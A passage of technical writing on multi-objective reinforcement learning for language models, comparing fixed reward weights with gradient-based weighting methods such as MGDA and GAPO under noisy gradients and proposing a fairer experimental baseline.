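Fixed weights add no bias, which is an advantage when gradients are very noisy. They also need only one backward pass, which leaves time for more sampling. Fang and colleagues measured the model update at 60 per cent of the time for each step. If half of that time goes to computing the second gradient, dropping it would allow about 40 per cent more responses in the same time, which would reduce the noise for every objective.

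Researchers who favour gradient-based weights can reply that finding good fixed weights takes a lot of compute, and that the best weights may change as one objective improves faster than another. Two reported improvements do not require reliable measurement of gradient conflict. Li and colleagues found better results with normalised gradients when preferences were fairly balanced, and Fang and colleagues found a large benefit from their length adjustment on helpfulness and harmlessness.

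Noise also makes gradient length a less reliable guide to which objective needs more training. Li and colleagues argue that their rescaling lets objectives with larger gradients, which still have room to improve, make more progress than MGDA allows. This is reasonable with exact gradients, but under heavy noise the length mostly reflects the variance of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, that variance is highest when the model succeeds half the time. It is equally low at success rates of 1 and 99 per cent, although an objective at 1 per cent has far more room to improve.

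If a safety reward's success rate rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. GAPO with p = 1, which divides each gradient by its noisy length, would then multiply that objective's gradient by a factor roughly five times as large as before, and most of the result would be noise.

Slowly changing weights are a reasonable compromise because they can respond to lasting changes in the rewards while keeping the covariance term small. However, smoothing does not correct weights computed from noisy gradient lengths. Fast RL adapts its weights without comparing gradients, and it beat MGDA on both HH-RLHF scores and on harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF.

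A fair test of conflict resolution would compare it with a fixed-weight baseline that scales each reward's advantages separately and tunes the weights with the same computing budget. A third group of runs could change the weights slowly using only the average rewards. All runs should use several random seeds and the same advantages, because Fang and colleagues found that changing the advantages affected mathematical accuracy more than any change they made to how the gradients were combined.
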